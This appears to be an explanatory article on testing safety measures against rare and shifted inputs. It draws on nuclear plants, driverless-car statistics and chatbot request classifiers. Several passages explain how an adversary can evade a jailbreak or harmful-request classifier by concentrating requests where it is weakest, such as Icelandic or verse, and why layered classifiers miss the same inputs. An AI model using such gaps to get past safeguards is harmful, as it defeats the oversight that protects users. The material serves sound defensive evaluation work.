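# Evaluating safety measures on rare and shifted inputs

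## Safety measures, the inputs they were tuned on, and the inputs they may meet

A safety measure is any device, rule or learned model meant to prevent or limit harm from a system. Examples include a sea wall in front of a power station, the routine that decides what a driverless car does after a collision, and the classifier that screens requests to a chatbot. Designers tune these measures on the conditions they expect: wave heights from the historical record, crashes from a catalogue of crash types, or requests labelled harmful or harmless. Evaluating a safety measure on rare and shifted inputs means asking how well it works on conditions that are rare or absent in that data, and how to find this out before harm occurs. Reliability engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have all studied this question, each group using its own vocabulary.

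### The design range and the operational profile

Nuclear engineers call the conditions a plant must survive its *design basis*. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines this as the "range of conditions and events taken explicitly into account" in the design, such that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. An event inside that range is a design-basis event. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Design-basis accident*, designers must postulate certain accidents and build the plant to withstand them with its essential safety systems intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives examples, including the rupture of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that circulates water through the core. One numerical limit is that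 the pressure in the vessel must stay below 110% of its design value during a transient, which is a lesser disturbance than an accident.

The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers accident sequences that could happen but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The limit of the design basis is therefore a judgement about probability, and events can exceed it, as the 2011 tsunami did when it came over the sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi. Regulators plan for such events to some extent. Of the five levels of defence in the IAEA glossary, the third controls accidents within the design basis and the fourth deals with severe conditions beyond it.

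The *design range* of any safety measure is the set of conditions for which designers built, tuned and tested it. Designers can state the limit of a sea wall's range in metres, and a wall that holds back a five-metre wave will also hold back a four-metre one. Software inputs have no such order, since a single bit out of thousands may be all that separates an input that runs correctly from one that does not. Musa and Ackerman (1989) made this point in *Quantifying Software Validation*, and added that any program of interest has far too many input combinations to test. The range of a learned classifier is even harder to establish because usually nobody has written it down. The examples used in tuning imply it only loosely, and two engineers can reasonably disagree about whether it includes a harmful request in rhyming verse.

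Musa and Ackerman addressed the problem by specifying a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, which they called its *operational profile*. Testers draw test cases in proportion to the profile, so the failure rate they measure should match the rate in the field. The procedure allows one deliberate departure, called testing compression, in which testers pick cases with little repetition to find failures sooner and then correct the result. In Musa and Ackerman's worked project the compression factor was two, so they expected half the measured failure rate in operation. This correction requires knowing how the test mix differs from the field mix, which developers of learned classifiers often cannot know.

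An input can belong to the operational profile and still lie outside the design range. For example, it may occur once in a million uses, in a form that no designer anticipated. The *tail* is the set of rare inputs or outputs where the risk is greatest.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most learned classifiers return a score, and a developer chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the classifier blocks a request or raises an alarm. The threshold affects two error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful inputs that it does not flag, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and usually raises the miss rate.

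Developers choose the threshold using a *calibration set*, a group of examples set aside for the purpose. Often it holds only harmless examples, because these are plentiful. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a language model into answering what it should refuse), uses 200 harmless prompts and a false positive budget of 5%. The threshold is then the score that ten of the 200 exceed. A cautious operator may want a stricter threshold. *CyberCane* (2026), a paper on phishing mail, compares three rules: use the whole budget, use a quarter of it, or set the threshold at the highest score of any legitimate message in the validation set. With 200 prompts and a 5% budget, these rules would leave ten, two and zero harmless examples above the threshold.

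A calibration set of that size pins the false positive rate down only roughly. A proposition in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) supplies a bound. If the budget is q and the calibration set holds m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false positive rate is no more than

q + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

With q at 5%, m at 200 and δ at 5%, the second term is 9.6 percentage points, so the false positive rate is guaranteed only to be at most 14.6%. With 20,000 examples, that limit falls to about 6%. The bound is pessimistic, since the rate typically varies by about 1.5 points with 200 examples. But its width matters less than its requirement that the calibration examples, all of them harmless, come from the same distribution as the harmless inputs the classifier will later receive. The bound also doesn't limit the miss rate, because no harmful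 examples were used to choose the threshold. A developer who has kept to the false positive budget therefore still has to measure detection separately.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. The classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. A reviewer who spends one minute on each alarm needs about four working weeks to check them all, and won't see the 10 harmful requests the classifier missed. Overall accuracy is a useless summary here because this classifier is right on 99.0% of requests, while one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%.

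Researchers often want to judge a classifier before anyone has chosen a threshold. They plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the *area under the ROC curve*. This area equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful input scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

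The area under the ROC curve can make a safety measure look better than it is. If a classifier scores every harmful input above 97% of the harmless inputs and below the remaining 3%, its area is 0.97, which looks excellent. But a developer who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% must set the threshold above every harmful input, so the classifier catches none of them. One remedy, which *CyberCane* uses, is to compute the area only where the false positive rate is at most 2% and rescale it so that 0.5 again represents chance. On that scale, this classifier scores just under 0.5.

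### Heavy use with no change in the distribution

Enough use will expose a safety measure to inputs that its testers never saw, even if nothing about the world has changed. In Musa and Ackerman's model, the expected number of failures is proportional to the amount of execution if the software and its operational profile stay the same. If the service in the example grows to a hundred million requests a day with the same mix, the classifier still misses 10% of harmful requests, which is now 1,000 a day.

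If a kind of input has probability p on each request, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in ten million, a test set of 100,000 requests drawn faithfully from real traffic has about a 1% chance of containing such an input, while a service with a hundred million daily requests receives about ten a day. The same formula applies to sea walls. If the sea has a one in a thousand chance of overtopping a wall each year, the wall has about a 5% chance of failing in fifty years, and the owner of a hundred such walls should expect about five to fail in that time.

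In these cases the test set was representative but too small. More testing of the same kind would have helped in principle, though the amount needed may be impractically large.

### Changes in the distribution

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of inputs used to tune or test a safety measure and the mix it receives in use. A larger sample from the first mix doesn't correct for this shift, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on that mix.

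Researchers long used different names for the same concepts in dataset shift, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed a common set in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They write x for the input and y for its correct label, and they sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

- In *covariate shift* the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays as it was. People begin to ask a chatbot about other subjects, or in other languages, but a given request is as harmful as before.
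- In *prior probability shift* the frequency of the labels P(y) changes, while the inputs within each label, P(x|y), look the same. An epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms.
- In *concept shift* the relation between input and label changes. A phrase that was innocent last year is now slang for a drug.

Under pure prior probability shift, a classifier's two error rates stay the same, because each is measured on inputs with one label only. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier would raise 9,900 false alarms, catch 9,000 harmful requests and miss 1,000, so nearly half its alarms would be correct. Covariate shift can raise or lower both error rates, depending on whether the inputs that have become common are easy or hard to classify. Pure concept shift leaves P(x) unchanged, so an operator who watches only the incoming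 requests cannot detect it.

Covariate shift can involve a new mix of familiar kinds of input or inputs that had no counterpart in the tuning data, and the two have different practical implications. The way the data were collected is often the cause. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of social surveys, in which researchers can reach students at their own university more easily than prisoners. A lender has a harder version of the problem because its records contain no repayment outcomes for the applicants it turned away.

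Adversaries can also cause shift. A spammer, for example, studies what gets through the filter and sends more of it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift, and tends to produce the general kind, in which several parts of the distribution change at once. In 2012 they considered shifts that change both the inputs and their relation to the labels impossible to solve. Even when an adversary causes only covariate shift, the new inputs are concentrated where the classifier is weakest, unlike in ordinary drift.

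### Density ratios and small categories

The *density ratio*, P_use(x) / P_test(x), measures the size of a covariate shift at a particular input x. It is how many times as likely the input is during use as in the test data. A ratio of 1 means no change for that input.

If 96 of the 100 harmful requests were in English and 4 in Icelandic, and the classifier missed 6 of the English ones and all 4 of the Icelandic ones, its detection rate would still be 90%, even though it detected nothing in Icelandic. The average miss rate weights each category's miss rate by its share of the requests, so a category with a 4% share can add at most four percentage points to the average. A category with a 0.1% share can add at most 0.1 points, which is too little to distinguish from the sampling noise of about one point in a test on 1,000 harmful requests.

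When the mix of harmful requests in use shifts to 60% English and 40% Icelandic, the density ratio is 0.60/0.96 = 0.625 for English and 0.40/0.04 = 10 for Icelandic. If the miss rate within each language stays the same, weighting each old test result by its density ratio gives an estimate of the new overall miss rate. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe this correction for covariate shift in general. The six English misses count 0.625 each and the four Icelandic misses count 10 each, which adds up to 43.75 per hundred tests. The miss rate has risen from 10% to almost 44% with no change to the classifier.

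An operator might notice very little of this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the whole population of inputs, from local covariate shift, which affects only certain subregions. The move towards Icelandic is extremely local, involving 36 requests in a million.

The weighted estimate is also less certain than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from four tests, each counted ten times, and if the classifier had caught one of those four, the estimate would have been about 34%. A common rule of thumb calculates the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, these hundred tests are about as informative as 23 drawn directly from the new mix. If the test set had contained no Icelandic, the ratio used to weight the Icelandic tests would have had zero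 in its denominator, and no reweighting could have produced an estimate. The lender has the same problem with any type of applicant it has always refused.

An adversary who discovers the gap will send all their harmful requests in Icelandic, rather than 40% of them. Once every harmful request is in Icelandic, the density ratio for that language is 1/0.04 = 25, and the overall miss rate equals the Icelandic miss rate of 100%. Against such an adversary, the miss rate that matters is the one for the worst category they can find. In this example, the developer had tested that category four times.

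## How much failure-free testing can show

Many safety measures pass every test their developers give them. That result is harder to interpret than a clear failure, such as a classifier missing four Icelandic requests out of four, which at least shows that something is wrong. A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is looser than most people expect.

### The 3/n bound

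Suppose a safety measure fails on each test with an unknown probability p, and the tests are independent draws from the mix of inputs it will receive in use. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. The usual convention is to reject every value for which the chance of a clean run is below 5%. The largest value that survives satisfies

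(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is three failures in 10,000. A service that answers a billion queries a day could therefore fail 300,000 times a day without contradicting its test record. Its true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot show whether it is. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests, which means checking as many answers as the service gives in three days.

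The 95% describes the test procedure, in that a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit would pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Calculating that probability requires some belief about the system's failure rate before the tests began. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

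The bound uses only the number of passes. Methods that extrapolate from risk scores, or that steer sampling towards failures, are meant to improve on it by using more information about each test.

### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation sets a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for the most critical systems. By the 3/n bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of failure-free operation. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

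Two 1993 papers made this a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that testers cannot measure such low rates in any practical amount of time. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which several teams each write a version of the same program, testers measure a modest failure rate for each version, and engineers multiply the rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at the required level would take as much testing as measuring the complete system's failure rate directly.

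Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Consider an assessor who knows nothing about a system's failure rate λ, treats all values as equally plausible, and then watches the system run for t hours without failing. The assessor's updated belief about λ has density t·e^(−λt). Averaging e^(−λs), the chance of surviving another s hours, over that density gives

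t / (t + s).

After a year without failure, the system has a 50% chance of getting through the next year without one and a 10% chance of getting through the next nine. An assessor would need to see 990 failure-free years to be 99% sure of ten more. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the trend in failures as programmers fix bugs and the record of earlier products. They judged that this evidence could improve on testing alone, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

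Some critical software probably does have a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, but its developers cannot demonstrate this by testing before people start to depend on it. Neither paper shows that critical software is unreliable.

### Driverless miles as statistical evidence

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far a driverless fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

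Showing that cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles. Zhao and colleagues quote the RAND figure as 4.97 billion miles for a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. Chance alone makes a count of 43 vary by six or seven, so a difference of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing.

The largest driverless fleet has now covered almost the first of these distances. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. But the record is not free of deaths. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and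 died after another car hit him.

Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death belongs in the total. Even if it were the only one, the 95% upper limit would be 4.7 deaths per 271 million miles, or about 1.75 per 100 million, which is above the human rate. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and there would be a one in five chance of seeing one or none. The fleet has therefore driven too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also notes that Waymo lacks the miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

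The evidence is much stronger for more common harms. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, it reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

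An independent study supports the direction of this result on a smaller sample. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 222 billion miles of human driving (Carrier Management, 2026). The crash rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

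All these figures come from the roads where the cars drove. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of its five areas gets appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. The total also spans years of software changes, so it averages over many versions of the driver. Before each release, Waymo makes a separate case that the new version is safe enough, and it does not use these results to do so.

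### When the operational profile changes

The miles from Phoenix are weak evidence about a snowy city because a failure rate depends on both the system and its operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines a vehicle's failure probability as an average over driving scenarios, weighted by how often each one occurs. As with the Icelandic requests, a change in the weights alone can change the average.

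A system with two kinds of input shows how large the effect can be. It fails on one in a million common inputs and one in a hundred rare inputs, and the rare inputs rise from 0.1% of the total to 5%.

| | Failure rate | Share before | Failures per million inputs | Share after | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Rare inputs | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 5% | 500 |
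| All inputs | | | 11 | | 501 |

The total failure rate rises about 46-fold, from 11 to 501 per million. Testing on the old profile would probably have missed the problem, because a sample of 10,000 tests contains about ten rare inputs and the system has a 90% chance of passing all 10,000. If it passes, the 3/n upper bound on the failure rate is 300 per million, which is correct for the old profile but too low for the new one.

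### Bounds for a profile that differs from the tests

A developer who can say how far the profile might shift can raise the upper limit on the failure rate to allow for it. If the density ratio is at most W for every input, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of W, so the upper limit after n failure-free tests is 3W/n. In the example, the rare inputs become 50 times as common, so 10,000 failure-free tests give a limit of 1.5%. This limit is valid but 30 times the true rate. If deployment includes inputs that the tests could never have contained, no finite W exists.

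Another bound covers new inputs too. The failure rate cannot rise by more than the share of the traffic that has changed. In the example, 4.9% of the traffic has moved from common to rare inputs, so the failure rate would rise by 4.9 percentage points if the system failed on all of it. Adding this to the ordinary limit gives a bound of about 4.9%. Further testing on the old profile cannot bring this bound below 4.9%, because all the remaining uncertainty is about the traffic that moved.

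*Stratified testing* gives a tighter result. The tester divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and chooses how many tests to run in each, instead of allocating them according to the profile. To get a bound for the whole system, the tester calculates an upper limit for each stratum, weights the limits by the profile expected in use, and adds them. With two strata, each limit has to hold with 97.5% confidence for both to hold together with 95% confidence, which raises the numerator of each limit from 3 to about 3.7.

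If 10,000 tests follow the old profile, only ten fall in the rare stratum, and if all ten pass, the upper bound on the failure rate there is 31%. With rare inputs at 5% of traffic, the bound for the whole system is about 1.6%. If the tester instead runs 5,000 tests in each stratum and all pass, the bound is 0.074% for each stratum and for any mix of the two. For the system in the example, though, the 5,000 rare tests would almost certainly produce failures, about 50 of them, and the developer would learn of the weakness before the traffic changed.

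The method works only if the tests within each stratum follow the frequencies of real use. Zhao and colleagues set this condition for estimating a vehicle's reliability from tests on selected driving scenarios, which requires testers to know the distribution of inputs both across the strata and within them. If an adversary picks the hardest inputs inside a stratum, the condition is violated and the bound no longer applies.

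Many test programmes use strata only to check coverage, without assigning them frequencies. The 2025 paper points out that a developer can cover every category of scenario and still have no estimate of the remaining risk. Counting the bugs found doesn't provide that estimate either. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing them would have done little for reliability.

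### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, and the 3/n bound does not use this knowledge. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody has evidence for a complete prior distribution, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the tests produce few failures or none, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

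*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the system meets an engineering goal, meaning that its failure rate is no higher than some value ε.
- The failure rate is certainly no lower than some tiny value, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

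Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is no higher than p. When testing produces no failures, this worst prior has only two points. It places probability θ at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable rate is most likely to produce no failures.

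The calculation then compares two hypotheses, that the death rate per mile is p and that it is a lower rate, ε. After n failure-free miles, the odds in favour of the lower rate have grown by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n). Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the lower rate has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. The odds must grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million failure-free miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs them to grow by a factor of 171.

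| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90% prior confidence, and the other two come from the same formula. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts with 90% confidence needs about 200 million fewer, entirely because of the prior.

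That assessor therefore has to justify 90% confidence, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. They also point to simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these backups by conventional methods because the backups need not rely on machine learning. A classifier that screens chatbot requests usually has no such backup and only a short history of comparable systems, so 90% prior confidence would be hard to defend.

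Salako and Zhao (2022), who use the method, acknowledge the problem. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, they call eliciting a prior from an assessor an open problem for Bayesian approaches, and they recommend repeating the calculation with different beliefs to see whether the conclusion holds. With the figures above it would not hold, because lowering confidence from 90% to 50% quadruples the required mileage.

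The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues warn that if an assessor takes the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, and uses it to calculate another, such as the expected failure rate, the result will be too optimistic.

The method also applies when the environment changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million failure-free miles in one city, enough to support the claim there, and its developer wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further miles are needed. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car must drive about 19 million failure-free miles in the second city, and at 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the requirement in the first city because the assessor has no direct belief that the car meets its engineering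 goal in the second. The assessor has only 80% confidence that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, which leaves plenty of room for a pessimistic prior.

When Zhao and colleagues' formula is applied to the human death rate, a single death raises the requirement for the assessor with 90% confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase comes from the second belief, which had no effect while there were no deaths. In the worst prior, a good car now has the lowest failure rate the assessor allows, one death in 10^15 miles. A death would be nearly impossible with such a car, so seeing one is strong evidence that the car is bad.

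### Failure records that leave out detail

Once failures occur, the result also depends on what the operator recorded about them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this for a monitor that watches a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing something dangerous (a miss). Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while others record only that there was one.

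Until the monitor fails, every version of the calculation requires the same number of tests, whether or not the log records the kind of failure. After one failure, the required numbers differ. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further correct classifications would restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. For a monitor that had made about 9 × 10^11 correct classifications before it failed, the number was about 10^10 if the log omitted the kind of failure and 10^13 if the log included it.

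A more detailed log makes the assessor more demanding. Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. The assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor almost never intervenes needlessly and that nearly all of its few errors are misses, so under the most pessimistic prior this failure is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log records only "failure", the error could have been a miss, which a good monitor is more likely to make. A calculation that leaves out the type of failure is therefore too optimistic, even though the assessor chose the worst prior available.

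If the assessor cannot put any lower limit on each kind of error separately, they cannot rule out that a good monitor would never intervene needlessly. A single needless intervention then reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, and no number of clean tests can restore it.

Salako and Muhammad connect this to earlier work by Popov, who compared two assessments of a driverless vehicle. One modelled the vehicle's modes of operation separately, while the other used conservative Bayesian inference and ignored the modes. The conservative assessment was not always the more cautious one, because the method is guaranteed to be conservative only for the evidence and statistical model used in the calculation. When logs don't record whether each failure was a false positive or a miss, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible split between the two and reporting the lowest.

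The thousandfold gap appears only after nearly a trillion classifications, and the study's reliability targets are illustrative. Its lesson about logging also applies at smaller scales, although the detail can be hard to obtain. When the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened if it had not braked, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

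### Tests that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and paraphrases each one 100 times. If the classifier always treats paraphrases of the same request alike, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. If it passes them all, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give.

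Salako and Zhao studied a more general form of the problem, in which the outcome of one test affects the next. Their example is a target of no more than one failure per 10,000 demands, set for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. If the tests are independent, 99% confidence that the system meets this target requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. In the extreme case of dependence, every test repeats the outcome of the first, so a system that fails slightly more often than the target allows has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

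This extreme case matters even if the assessor thinks it unlikely. Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor who saw a 5% chance that successive outcomes were positively correlated. As clean tests accumulated, conservative confidence that the system met its target rose at first and then fell towards zero. It fell because a good system that fails on one demand in 100,000 has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while the bad system with correlated outcomes still has a 99.99% chance. A long enough clean run therefore suggests that something is wrong with the tests. They may be unrepresentatively easy, or the procedure that checks the answers may be missing failures.

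The fall towards zero depends on assuming that even a good system has some small failure rate. If the assessor has grounds to give some probability to the system having no faults at all, a long run without failures also supports that possibility. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which doubts about independence then matter much less.

Dependence also has physical causes. The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), describes inputs that drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. The paper extends the analysis to records that contain some failures, and reports cases where a failure-free record supports less confidence than a record with a few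 failures, because an isolated failure followed by successes is evidence that the system does not simply repeat its last outcome.

The companion paper also concludes that favourable test results will eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the system if that confidence is too low before testing and the assessor cannot rule out correlated outcomes. The developer then needs better evidence about the design, or tests that are demonstrably more independent, before a longer run without failures can help.

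## When several safety layers fail on the same inputs

Engineers rarely rely on a single safety measure where a failure could be catastrophic. Nuclear plants have several layers of protection, so that if one fire-suppression system fails, another can take over. Regulators call this *defence in depth*. A chatbot developer applies the same idea by using one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers.

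The arrangement invites a simple calculation. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful inputs, and harm follows only if both miss. Multiplying the miss rates gives one in 10,000 for the pair. This is correct if the layers fail independently, which means that an input that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. (In a cascade, where a small classifier chooses which requests a language model will examine, there is nothing to multiply, because the second layer never sees what the first one missed.)

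Butler and Finelli refused to multiply failure rates because nobody could confirm independence at the level required. A stronger reason comes from an older result that layers tend to fail on the same inputs even when separate teams develop them with no contact.

### Inputs that are hard for every layer

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) considers programs that separate teams write to the same specification. It gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all programs such teams might write that would fail on x. For a safety layer, the difficulty of a harmful input is the probability that a layer developed in a given way misses it.

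The average miss rate of one layer is the mean difficulty, E[θ], taken over the operational profile. On one particular input, two independently developed layers both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two layers' average failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Whenever difficulty varies, both layers fail on the same input more often than that product.

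Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. Seeing one coin land tails makes the second condition more likely, and so makes tails more likely for the other coin.

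Safety layers can have much more uneven difficulties than these coins. In the following example, 1% of harmful inputs are hard.

| Harmful inputs | Share | Each layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 90% | 81% |
| The rest | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| All | | 1% | 0.81% |

Each layer still misses about 1% overall, but the pair misses 0.81%, which is 81 times the estimate for layers that fail independently. The second layer catches only about a fifth of the first layer's misses. Ten such layers would miss 0.35%, and it would take 44 to reach 0.01%. If the traffic shifted so that hard inputs made up 10% of harmful requests, each layer would miss about 9% and the pair about 8%.

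Shared failures matter even when failure rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where about 99% of inputs are easy for every program and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed input difficulties, a majority vote needs seventeen programs to reach that level. Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulties for illustration because almost no data existed.

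Majority voting can do harm, because if more than half of the programs would fail on some input, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. With safety layers, any one layer can usually block a request by itself. Adding a layer then never increases misses, but it can add false alarms. Two layers that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag up to 2%.

### Testing two layers together

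The variance formula describes the average pair, and a particular pair may do better or worse. For two finished programs, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the probability that both fail as the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures. The paper concludes that developers must measure the level of dependence rather than assume it.

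It takes little work to check roughly whether two layers fail on the same inputs. A developer can send 1,000 harmful requests through the first layer, then send the ones it misses to the second. If each layer misses 1% of requests, the first will miss about ten. The second has about a 90% chance of catching all ten if the layers fail independently, but in the example above it would catch only about two.

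Even if the second layer catches all ten, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for such requests is 26%, so the developer can claim only that the pair misses no more than about 0.26% of harmful requests. Showing directly that the pair misses at most one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 harmful requests, based on the 3/n bound, without any getting past both layers.

### Layers designed to differ

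The Eckhardt and Lee model assumes that both layers come from the same development process, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the processes differ. One team might use another programming language or another way of testing. Each process, A or B, then has its own difficulty for every input, and the joint failure probability becomes

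P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two layers then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose layer A misses 90% of requests in verse, layer B misses 90% of requests in Icelandic, and each misses 0.1% of everything else. If verse and Icelandic each make up 1% of harmful requests and never overlap, each layer misses about 1% of harmful requests. Together they miss about one in 53,000, roughly a fifth of the rate expected if their misses were independent. But if half of the requests that are hard for A are also hard for B, the pair misses 0.41%, or 41 times the independent rate. Most of the benefit of combining the layers therefore depends on keeping the overlap very small.

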